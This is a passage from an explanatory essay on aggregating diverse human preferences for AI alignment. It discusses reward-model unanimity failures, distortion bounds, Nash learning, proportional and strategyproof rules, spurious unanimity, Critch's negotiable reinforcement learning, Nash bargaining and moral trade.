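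Their counterexample needs only two features, which we can call detail and accuracy. Answer P has 2 units of detail and 1 of accuracy, Q has 1 of each, and R has neither. Most raters value detail and accuracy equally, so they rank the answers P, Q, R. The others care only about brevity and rank them R, Q, P. Because the vote splits the same way on every pair, the best fit puts equal gaps between P and Q and between Q and R. P has one more unit of detail than Q, and Q has one more unit of each feature than R, so the gaps can be equal only if accuracy has a weight of zero.

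Adding a near-identical twin of each answer barely changes the fit. If R's twin has slightly less detail than R but enough extra accuracy to outweigh the loss for the majority, the majority will prefer it to R, and the minority will too because it is shorter. The reward model will still score it lower than R because it has less detail.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) constructs similar failures for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width with bounded parameters. The paper also proves that, under suitable assumptions, linear reward models respect unanimity if the comparisons in the data cover all directions in feature space evenly and have the same length. Real data will not look like this, but the result suggests that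 developers could reduce the problem by choosing or reweighting their comparisons.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) replaces the loss with a list of constraints. Its method first breaks any majority cycles by dropping some majority preferences, though never a unanimous one. It then looks for scores that fit the remaining preferences. Any solution it finds respects unanimity and ranks an answer first if that answer beats every other by majority.

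These proofs don't show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference, and large groups of raters are seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because one answer can easily be better than another on all of them.

### How much utility a rule can lose

Whether B deserved to win the original vote depends on how strongly the raters felt. The same rankings fit both of these sets of utilities:

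| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case: each of the 55 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| First case: each of the 45 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| First case: total | 55 | 94.5 | 4.5 |
| Second case: each of the 55 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second case: each of the 45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Second case: total | 95.5 | 50.5 | 42.75 |

In the first case, the 55 raters like B almost as much as A, and B has by far the higher total. In the second, the 45 raters like the two answers almost equally, and A has the higher total. Reward learning picks B both times, and majority rule picks A both times. Each gets little more than half of the best total in the case where it picks the answer with the lower total.

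Distortion measures this kind of risk as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable total utility and the total that a rule delivers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for raters whose choices are partly random. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a rater picks x over y with probability σ(b(u(x) − u(y))), where b is the rater's sharpness. At b = 10, a rater who values x at 1 and y at 0 almost always picks x, while one whose utilities for the two answers differ by only 0.2 picks the one they value more 88% of the time.

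Some randomness in raters' choices is useful, because raters who waver reveal that they find two answers close. The choices of sharp raters reveal little about whether a gap is large or merely noticeable. Suppose b is 10, 43 raters value x at 1 and y at 0, and 57 raters value x at 0 and y at 0.2. Then x gets about 43 votes from the first group and 7 from the second, so the vote is a tie, even though the total utility of x is 43 and that of y is about 11. If we swap the two answers, the vote is still a tie, so we cannot tell from the votes which answer is better. Picking one risks getting only about a quarter of the best total, while tossing a coin gets about 63% of it on average in either case.

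The losses can be larger when there are more answers. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about b/2 when b is large. At b = 10, every method therefore delivers only about a fifth of the best total for some populations. Reward learning without a penalty has a distortion of at least about b and at most on the order of b². With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion can grow exponentially with b, and can be unlimited if the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently.

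These bounds describe the worst possible population. A method with high distortion may do well when raters mostly agree, or when those who disagree have similar amounts at stake.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should choose their aggregation rule openly. They could, for instance, ask several people to rank the answers to each prompt and combine the rankings with a voting rule before training. But reasonable voting rules can disagree, as the paper shows with 23 voters:

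- 4 voters: A, B, C
- 4 voters: A, C, B
- 9 voters: B, C, A
- 4 voters: C, A, B
- 2 voters: C, B, A

A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so whichever option wins, a majority would have preferred another. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, elects B.

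A maximal lottery avoids the problem by choosing an option at random, with probabilities that come from a two-player game. Each player names an option, and the player whose option the majority prefers wins points equal to the margin. A maximal lottery is a way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. Here the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. Against an opponent who always names A, a player using this lottery loses 1 point when naming B and wins 7 when naming C, which averages out to zero. The average is also zero against an opponent who always names B or always names C.

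Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to a language model. Developers train the model so that raters would prefer its answers to any rival model's at least half the time, instead of fitting a score to each answer. They approximate this by training the model against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning has a distortion of about b/2, the lowest possible, with or without the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

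When one answer beats every other by majority, a maximal lottery always chooses it, so Nash learning picks A in the 55–45 example. In the first case in the table, this yields 55 units, while reward learning would yield 94.5. The method with the better worst-case guarantee can therefore do worse for a particular population. Maximal lotteries also have other flaws. Near-copies of an answer can affect them, though exact copies don't, and moving an answer up in some people's rankings can make it less likely to win.

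### Learning more from each rater

If each rater makes one comparison, an even vote could mean that nobody cares or that two camps feel strongly. Asking everyone the same question twice would help tell these apart, because indifferent raters would contradict themselves much more often than committed ones.

Halpern and colleagues review several results of this kind. Under mild assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common each is. Developers could then maximise whatever measure they choose, such as the product of utilities, which favours an answer worth 2 to everyone over one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. One comparison per rater doesn't provide enough information for that choice. Asking raters to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can also reveal more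 about how strong their preferences are.

The extra comparisons help only if the method takes into account which ones came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that for many standard rules, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries, the b/2 limit remains no matter how many comparisons each rater makes.

### Giving each group its share

If 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, a model trained by either reward learning or Nash learning will always give the first answer, unless a penalty prevents it. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should instead give each answer roughly as often as people rank it first.

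Pairwise votes set only an upper limit on the share of people who rank an answer first. Anyone who ranks an answer first votes for it in every comparison that includes it, so their share can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate. In the 55–45 example, the lowest win rates are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0 for C. The rule sets each answer's probability in proportion to its lowest win rate, so it gives A 55% of the time and B 45%. These probabilities exactly match the shares of people who rank each answer first, but with more answers the match is usually approximate.

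Kim and colleagues tested the proportional rule on pairwise votes simulated from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred reward learning's recommendation to a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, compared with 77% for Nash learning and 60% for the proportional rule. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's chance of being recommended by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest result. The proportional rule scored 0.49 and the other two scored 0. No rule can guarantee even weak proportionality and also always choose an option that beats every other by majority.

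Proportionality seems attractive for films and contested questions of value, but it is a poor principle for questions of fact. If a tenth of raters prefer a false answer about vaccines, a model shouldn't give that answer a tenth of the time.

Another approach is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) describes a method that extends the b/2 guarantee to every group on a list set in advance, even when the groups overlap. The method needs only one comparison per person, but the system must know which groups each user belongs to.

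The researchers trained their method on one simulated comparison per person, based on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and used other people's actual ratings to measure the results. They looked at six groups: everyone together, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. For each group, they calculated the ratio of how well the best fixed mix of coffees did to how well the method did, so lower is better. In the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08 for their method, 1.12 for serving coffees at random and 1.28 for Nash learning. Nash learning raised average satisfaction in the whole population but lowered it in several groups.

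### Raters who exaggerate

A rater who knows how the system combines judgements may be able to gain by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three people who rate an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it a 6, and the third thinks it deserves a 3. If the system takes the average, the result is 5 when the third rater reports honestly, but that rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. If the system takes the median, the result is 6 either way, so the third rater has no reason to lie.

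In the film test, a group that misreported its preferences raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under reward learning and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under a version of the proportional rule that leans slightly towards majority favourites, the gain was less than 0.1 points.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies such rules for choices between two options, assuming each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. One strategyproof rule, random dictatorship, picks a person at random for each question and answers as that person would. A single model can reproduce this rule's average effects, exactly or as closely as desired, without storing a separate model for each person.

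Ordinary reward learning can also be equivalent to asking a random rater. This happens if raters always choose what they prefer, the model picks each option with its fitted probability, and the questions in training resemble those in use. Further training towards the highest score removes the equivalence, which helps to explain why groups could gain by misreporting in the film test.

Random dictatorship can be very bad for total utility when a few people have a great deal at stake and almost everyone else has a slight preference the other way, because it will usually follow the slight preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such extreme pattern in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But in the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 people, some people did worse than they would have with random answers, whether the method was random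 dictatorship, reward learning or maximising total utility. Setting a minimum that nobody may fall below protected these people but lowered the average, and most of that loss came from protecting a small number of them.

### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2025). They argue that preferences are a poor summary of people's values, partly because some values can't be compared on a single scale. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

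The objection applies to pairwise ratings. One rater may pick an answer because it is accurate and another because it is flattering, but the ratings don't include those reasons, and better voting rules can't recover them.

But people disagree about standards too. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written set of principles already combines people's views, and that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues add that social choice theory applies to judgements and principles as well as preferences. They suggest that raters could explain their rankings by saying how well each answer satisfies each principle on a fixed list. A system could then learn to apply each principle separately, and a voting rule could combine the results. This would keep some record of people's reasons, but the designers would still have to choose the list and the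 rule.

Some companies have asked the public about such principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method trains a model on feedback from another model, which judges answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic's researchers wrote the original list. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They then trained an experimental model using the statements that had support across groups with different opinions. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge sample answers, compared their views with its own written rules for its models, and revised some of the rules. In both cases, the company decided how to turn the public's views into rules.

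## Agreement that rests on different beliefs

Pairwise ratings leave out people's reasons, and two people can want the same thing for reasons that cannot both be right. Suppose the household robot has one ticket to a sold-out concert on Saturday. Alice and Bob each value going at 1 and staying home at 0, and neither cares whether the other goes. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain on Friday, while Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. They have argued about it at length, and neither has changed their mind.

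The robot could toss a coin, which would give each of them a 50% chance of going. But both prefer a rule that gives the ticket to Alice if it rains on Friday and to Bob if it doesn't, because each thinks this rule gives them a 90% chance.

But there is still only one ticket. If the chance of rain is p, Alice's chance of going is p and Bob's is 1 − p, which add up to 1 whatever p is. The two values of 0.9 add up to 1.8 only because they come from incompatible forecasts.

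### Why the weighted sum fails

Harsanyi derived his weighted sum of utilities for prospects whose probabilities everyone accepts. If people use their own probabilities instead, his premises contradict one another. The ticket example shows this if we add a third outcome, in which nobody goes, and a roulette wheel whose odds everyone accepts.

Suppose the household as a group obeys expected utility theory. It then has a single probability of rain, p, and assigns a value *a* to Alice going and a value *b* to Bob going, with nobody going valued at 0. Both *a* and *b* must be positive. Sending Alice instead of nobody is better for her and makes no difference to Bob, so by the Pareto premise it is better for the group. The same holds for sending Bob.

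Now compare two ways of giving Alice a chance:

- Alice gets the ticket if it rains, and otherwise nobody does.
- The wheel gives Alice the ticket with a 90% chance, and otherwise nobody gets it.

Alice finds these equally good, and Bob stays at home either way. By the Pareto premise the group must find them equally good too, so p × *a* = 0.9 × *a*, and p is 0.9. But if Bob takes Alice's place in the comparison, he finds a ticket that depends on rain as good as a 10% chance on the wheel, so p × *b* = 0.1 × *b*, and p is 0.1.

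Mongin (1995) proved the general result in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*. No group preference can both obey the same axioms as its members' preferences and respect the strong Pareto principle that Harsanyi used. Under the same axioms, the weak Pareto principle that Arrow used allows only forms of dictatorship, in which the group adopts one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. For example, the household could adopt Alice's forecast and care only about whether she goes. People who share all their beliefs but discount the future at different rates face a similar contradiction.

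Mongin's theorem assumes, roughly, that nobody's beliefs or utilities are a weighted combination of other people's. Without this assumption, the Pareto principle can allow strange solutions. For example, if somebody must use the ticket, so that Alice's gain is exactly Bob's loss, the household can satisfy the principle by preferring that Alice goes and giving rain a probability of 95%, which is higher than either Alice or Bob gives it.

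### Spurious unanimity

One of the premises must be rejected, and most writers reject the Pareto principle, usually because they share Harsanyi's view that a group should be at least as rational as its members. Mongin attacks the principle more directly in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). Unanimity is spurious when people agree on what they prefer but disagree on the reasons.

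In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Half of them expect the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and people, and hope this will end a way of life they consider backward. The other half love that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing else. An international organisation has offered to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to build it.

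The argument is that anyone who ranks options on behalf of a society needs reasons for the ranking. A bare preference isn't a reason, so the reasons have to come from the people themselves, and here their reasons contradict each other. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea, though it may still be one. The argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational.

A critic could reply that Alice and Bob do share a reason, because both want the rule for offering a good chance of the ticket. Mongin accepts that the diagnosis depends on how finely we divide up reasons. In expected utility theory, the reasons are probabilities and utilities, and Alice and Bob disagree about both.

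*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) assigns numbers to the duellists' payoffs. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. Fighting is worthwhile for a man only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6, or about 83%. If both put their own chances at 85%, each expects a gain of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, so they fight. But one man will win and the other will die, so their combined payoff is always 1 − 5 = −4. If they are evenly matched, each should expect to lose 2.

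A small disagreement is enough to create such cases. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 60% and Bob at 55%. Both think rain is more likely than not, so they wouldn't both accept the original rule. But the robot can also spin a wheel that has an 87% chance of coming up red. Alice thinks the chance of both rain and red is about 52%, and Bob thinks it is about 48%. If Alice gets the ticket on rain and red, and Bob gets it otherwise, each expects a better than even chance of getting it, so both prefer this rule to a coin toss. Mongin shows that in the standard theory any difference in probabilities can produce spurious unanimity, provided the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

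### Respecting agreement only when people agree on the odds

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose applying the Pareto principle only when everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome of both options. If everyone is then indifferent between the options, society must be indifferent too.

They prove that a society obeying expected utility theory meets this condition exactly when it combines people's utilities and probabilities separately. Its utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities, with weights that add up to 1. The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition doesn't cover cases where beliefs differ. The proof starts from events that everyone considers exactly 50% likely. If one prize is given when such an event happens and another when it doesn't, nobody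 cares if the two prizes are swapped. Society must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 50%. The rest of the averaging rule follows from this.

With equal weights, the household puts the chance of rain at 50% and finds the bet as good as the coin toss. It therefore sees no value in an exchange that both members strictly prefer and that would leave nobody else worse off. The theorem also doesn't determine either set of weights, and it needs further conditions to rule out negative weights or a dictator.

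Averaging beliefs has its own problem, which Mongin illustrates with an urn holding 90 black balls and 10 white ones. Alice draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back, and then Bob does the same. Neither sees the other's ball. The robot asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls, meaning none or two. Both drew white. Each thinks the other probably drew black, so each answers 10%, and the average is 10%. But anyone who knows how the draws worked can infer from the two answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

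Alice and Bob gave the same figure, so this case would look like agreement on the odds. The averaging rule is reasonable for people who have already shared what they know, but it can give badly wrong results when people have different evidence, as experts on a panel usually do.

### Telling bets from other trades

In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) ask when a unanimous preference for one option over another deserves respect. They don't try to give society a complete ranking. They add one test to the ordinary Pareto principle: there must be some single belief that, if everyone involved held it, would make them all prefer the option. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

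The concert bet fails the test because it is better than a coin toss for Alice only if p is above 0.5, and for Bob only if p is below 0.5. But a deal can pass even when people seriously disagree. In the paper's example, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose her $1 million investment if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but can't face the risk. Barry, an investor, thinks it has a 30% chance and offers to invest the $1 million in return for half the profit. On his forecast, he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would want the deal if they shared any probability above 1/6, so their disagreement isn't what makes it attractive.

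A practical advantage is that nobody has to find out what the parties really believe. A regulator who knows roughly how two pension funds value gains and losses could ask them to name a single forecast under which both would benefit from a proposed swap.

Because it is so cautious, the criterion often gives no ranking. It doesn't approve the bet, for example, but it doesn't rank the coin toss above the bet either. Its verdict also depends on how we describe the possibilities. Suppose we add a state of the world that everyone considers impossible, in which the bet brings all parties eternal bliss. A shared belief in that state would make everyone want the bet, so the bet would now meet the criterion. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this and advise care in choosing the states. They could exclude such cases by allowing only averages of the parties' actual beliefs to count as the shared belief,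 but they point out that when two people disagree, both may be wrong.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, do restrict themselves to those averages. Their example is a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure it was natural down and Wilson was 90% sure it wasn't. The loser would pay the winner $100, and the winner would spend $50 replacing the pillow, which they had to cut open to find out. Each expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. But whoever is right, the $100 only changes hands, and together they are $50 poorer.

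The paper calls an outcome belief-neutral inefficient if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs. The pillow bet is belief-neutral inefficient because a direct payment between the two men would have saved the pillow and left both better off under any such belief. This criterion can therefore classify a bet as inefficient, which the no-betting test cannot do. The concert bet is not inefficient by this criterion. Someone uses the ticket in any case, so the robot could not improve one person's chances without reducing the other's under any single forecast. The bet would become inefficient if settling it cost anything.

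Belief-neutral comparisons can also fail to give an answer. Suppose Wilson thought there was a 90% chance that the pillow was poisonous, Stiglitz thought there was a 10% chance, and destroying a poisonous pillow was worth $100 to the public. The bet's expected total is then +$85 on Wilson's belief and −$35 on Stiglitz's, so the criterion doesn't rank it. Averaging the two beliefs gives +$25, which favors the bet, but it requires taking a position on how likely poison is.

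Brunnermeier and colleagues assume that the planner knows someone's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. They rely partly on a well-known result about rational people who share the same prior beliefs. If each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows it, and so on, they can't keep disagreeing just because they have different private information. Alice and Bob must therefore have started from different priors, or one of them is handling evidence badly. In the first case, it is less clear that the planner has an error to correct.

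### A machine that settles the bet

These repairs all weaken the Pareto principle. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, keeps the full principle and gives up fixed weights instead. The paper considers two principals (people or groups for whom a machine acts) who must agree on the machine's policy before it starts. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, as each judges by their own beliefs.

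Critch's theorem describes every such policy. After observing o, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w_A · P_A(o) · E_A[u_A | o] + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B[u_B | o]

Here w_A is Alice's starting weight, P_A(o) is the probability she assigned to what the machine has observed, and E_A[u_A | o] is the utility she would now expect from the action. The second term is the same expression for Bob. The machine's priorities therefore shift towards whichever principal predicted its observations better.

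The proof uses the fact that the machine can choose between policies at random before it starts, so any mixture of two achievable results is also achievable. This means that each Pareto-optimal policy maximises w_A × (Alice's expected utility) + w_B × (Bob's expected utility) for some weights. Each expected utility is a sum over possible observations, with each term multiplied by the probability that the principal gives to that observation. What the machine does after seeing rain affects only the terms for rain, so it should maximise their weighted sum, which is the formula above.

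With starting weights of 0.5 each, the concert ticket works out as follows:

| Observation | Alice's priority | Bob's priority | Ticket goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | Alice |
| No rain | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Bob |

This is the rule both of them wanted. If Alice's starting weight were above 0.9, she would get the ticket whatever the weather. The theorem does not set the starting weights, and even a policy that serves only Alice can be Pareto-optimal, so the principals still have to bargain over the weights.

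A machine with equal fixed weights could produce the same result by luck, because giving the ticket to either person would score the same and it might break the tie in the right way. Critch rules this out with an example in which the machine can divide a cake. Each person values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the whole cake goes to whoever is right, each of them expects a value of 27. A machine with fixed weights gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above ⅔, gives Bob the whole cake if it is below ⅓, and halves the cake in between. At the two borderline weights, it can either halve the cake or give it all to the favoured person. In every case, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

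The shift can become extreme over a long period. Suppose Alice says each day has a 60% chance of rain and Bob says 40%, and they start with equal weights. Each rainy day multiplies Alice's weight relative to Bob's by 1.5, and each dry day divides it by 1.5. If it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, her interests then count about 3,300 times as much as his.

Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They showed that it can treat its task as a single planning problem in which a hidden coin flip has picked one of the two principals, whose beliefs about the world are correct and whose utility the agent should maximise. The starting weights are the odds of the flip, and ordinary learning from evidence then shifts the priorities correctly.

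The agent moved around a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would slip. On a lake without slips, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the first principal's weight had grown about sixfold relative to the second's. On a slippery lake, the first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero, and no later evidence could have restored it. Principals who claim to be certain therefore risk permanently losing all their weight in the agent's decisions.

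### Honouring the bet or refusing it

The case for honouring the bet is that otherwise the principals may not share a machine at all. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers two nations that must decide whether to build a powerful AI system together. If the joint system offers each of them less than it could, they may race to build separate systems, with less time to make either one safe. When they sign, both sides expect more from a policy that settles their bets, and nobody has to decide first whose forecasts are right.

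The contract looks worse to the loser afterwards. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the principals remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. Desai and colleagues simulated the reward the losing principal would expect at each step. On the lake without slips, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then fell sharply. At that point a real principal might pull out. Bob can probably live with missing one concert, but a country whose weight in a shared system has fallen by a factor of thousands has much more reason to break the agreement. The argument from cooperation is therefore strongest for small or quickly settled bets, or where something outside the machine enforces the contract.

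The case for refusing is that the extra value doesn't exist on any consistent view of the world. At least one of the principals likes the policy because of a mistaken forecast, and the policy then gives that person's interests less weight for that mistake. If it rains, Bob's interests get less weight, even though he wants to hear the concert just as much as before.

Mongin separates the Pareto principle, which concerns what a society should prefer, from the democratic idea that people may decide for themselves, and doubts that spurious unanimity seriously threatens the democratic idea. If Alice and Bob own the robot and both signed the rule, the robot can follow it as a contract, without judging that the bet is good for them. A government or developer that chooses a policy for people who never agreed to it cannot justify the policy that way. It can use their preferences only as evidence of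 what would be good for them, and preferences that rest on incompatible forecasts are poor evidence.

Pitis also objects that the bargained policy is wasteful when the machine has better information than its principals, because the formula evaluates each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs. A machine that served the duellists would arrange the duel even if it knew they were evenly matched and each would lose 2 in expectation. Similarly, if the robot has a reliable forecast that puts the chance of rain at 99%, the concert "bet" is close to a gift to Alice, and Bob has accepted it only because he doesn't know the forecast.

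Pitis suggests trying to bring everyone's probabilities together, for instance by judging all the principals' interests by the machine's own beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem then applies again, with fixed weights. The easiest way to do this is to show Alice and Bob the forecast before they sign. Critch's theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but if they both trust the forecast, they will no longer disagree and will have nothing left to bet on. If Bob doesn't trust it, the robot must either act on a belief it has good reason to think is false or overrule him, and he may refuse to share a robot that would overrule him.

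## Bargaining, trade and uncertainty between value systems

Bob's power to refuse gives him an influence that a weighted sum of utilities ignores. Bargaining theorists account for this power by working out what each party would get without an agreement, then looking for an agreement that both prefer. This does not require a common scale for the parties' utilities.

### The Nash bargaining solution

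A bargaining problem has two parts. One is the set of outcomes that the parties could agree on, including lotteries. The other is the disagreement point, which is the utility each party gets if they fail to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains over the disagreement point:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u is a person's utility from the agreement and d is that person's utility without one. In the earlier example, X gave Ann 10 and Bob 0, Y gave them 6 and 1, and Z gave them 0 and 2. If both get 0 without a deal, this is the same as the plain product rule, so the solution is again Y. No lottery over these options gives a higher product. For instance, an even chance of X or Y gives Ann 8 and Bob 0.5, a product of 4.

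Rescaling either person's utilities doesn't change this result, and it didn't change the plain product rule's choice either. But adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities made the plain product rule switch to X. Here, we measure gains relative to no deal, and Bob's utility from no deal also rises by 10, so his gains stay the same and Y still wins.

Nash showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out as follows:

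- *Scale invariance.* Changing the zero or unit of anyone's utility doesn't change the solution.
- *Pareto optimality.* No available outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- *Symmetry.* If the parties are in identical positions, they get the same utility.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Removing an outcome that the parties wouldn't have chosen makes no difference. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different requirement.)

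Ann and Bob's case shows how the proof works. Scale invariance allows us to divide Ann's utilities by 6, so X, Y and Z are worth (1.67, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Each pair adds up to 2 or less, and so does the pair for any lottery. Suppose a larger problem let Ann and Bob share 2 units in any way they liked. Their positions would be identical, so they would get equal amounts by symmetry and waste nothing by Pareto optimality, which means each would get 1. The real problem is this larger one with some outcomes removed. Since (1, 1) is still available as Y, the independence axiom implies that Y is the solution.

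Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, proved that requiring each party to gain something from the deal can replace the Pareto axiom. The independence axiom is more controversial, since removing someone's best outcome might reasonably lower what they aspire to. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, also points out a framing problem: the axioms give a different answer if the parties measure what each sacrifices compared with an ideal outcome, instead of what each gains compared with no deal.

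### Outside options and threats

Suppose Ann could get 5 by herself, while Bob would still get 0. Y now gives her a gain of only 1. The solution becomes a lottery with a ⅜ chance of X and a ⅝ chance of Y, which raises Ann's expected utility from 6 to 7.5 and lowers Bob's from 1 to 0.625. Ann does better because she needs a deal less, even though their preferences over X, Y and Z haven't changed.

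Threats work in the same way. Suppose Ann has no such outside option, but can credibly threaten to wreck Bob's car if the talks fail, which would cost her 1 and him 10. The disagreement point is then −1 for Ann and −10 for Bob:

| | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11 | 10 | 110 |
| Y | 7 | 11 | 77 |
| Z | 1 | 12 | 12 |

X wins, so Ann gets her favourite outcome, Bob gets 0, and the car is never touched.

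This may be a fair prediction of how self-interested people bargain, but it is a much less attractive rule for a planner or a machine, because it rewards whoever can do the most damage while harming themselves least. John Rawls objected that giving people shares according to their threat advantage is not a conception of justice. A planner could choose a disagreement point that excludes threats, such as an equal split or everyone's existing legal rights. But that choice is an ethical judgement, and it affects the result much as the choice of weights affects Harsanyi's sum.

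### Moral trade

People who disagree about ethics can often help each other. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty.

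Suppose Victoria's 1% donation comes to $400 a year. On her scale, Paul's new diet is worth 10 and the donation is a loss of 4, after counting the good it does. On Paul's scale, the donation is worth 9 and giving up meat is a loss of 2. Victoria gains 6 and Paul gains 7, each by their own standards, and nobody has to decide how many animals are worth one person.

Trade is possible even between opponents. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the two campaigns are equally effective, the donations cancel out. Both would rather give the $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity that they both support. Trade can also benefit them both when they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other's. The two donations together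 are then worth as much to each of them as $500 for their own side. They should still trade if both think a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own campaign.

Two people who value different projects may need a lottery to cooperate. They could achieve more by working together on one project, but each would rather work alone than help with the other's. Suppose that, for each of them, working alone is worth 4, getting help 9 and giving help 3. If they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 6 instead of 4. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could donate to the other's favourite charity.

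Voters have made such trades. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of minor candidates in swing states with supporters of major candidates in safe states so they could swap votes. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the Republicans against donations to the Democrats and send both to charity. It closed before any trades took place, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

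### Trust, extortion and false claims

Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats, which Ord calls a problem of factual trust. Ordinary commercial remedies can help. The parties can show each other receipts, leave a deposit that they lose if they cheat, or agree that either can end the deal at any time.

Counterfactual trust is harder to establish. Victoria gains nothing if Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, and Paul may not know whether he was. No contract can settle this, and it becomes harder to judge the longer the deal lasts. Ord thinks the problem is smallest in short deals between friends or people of known good character.

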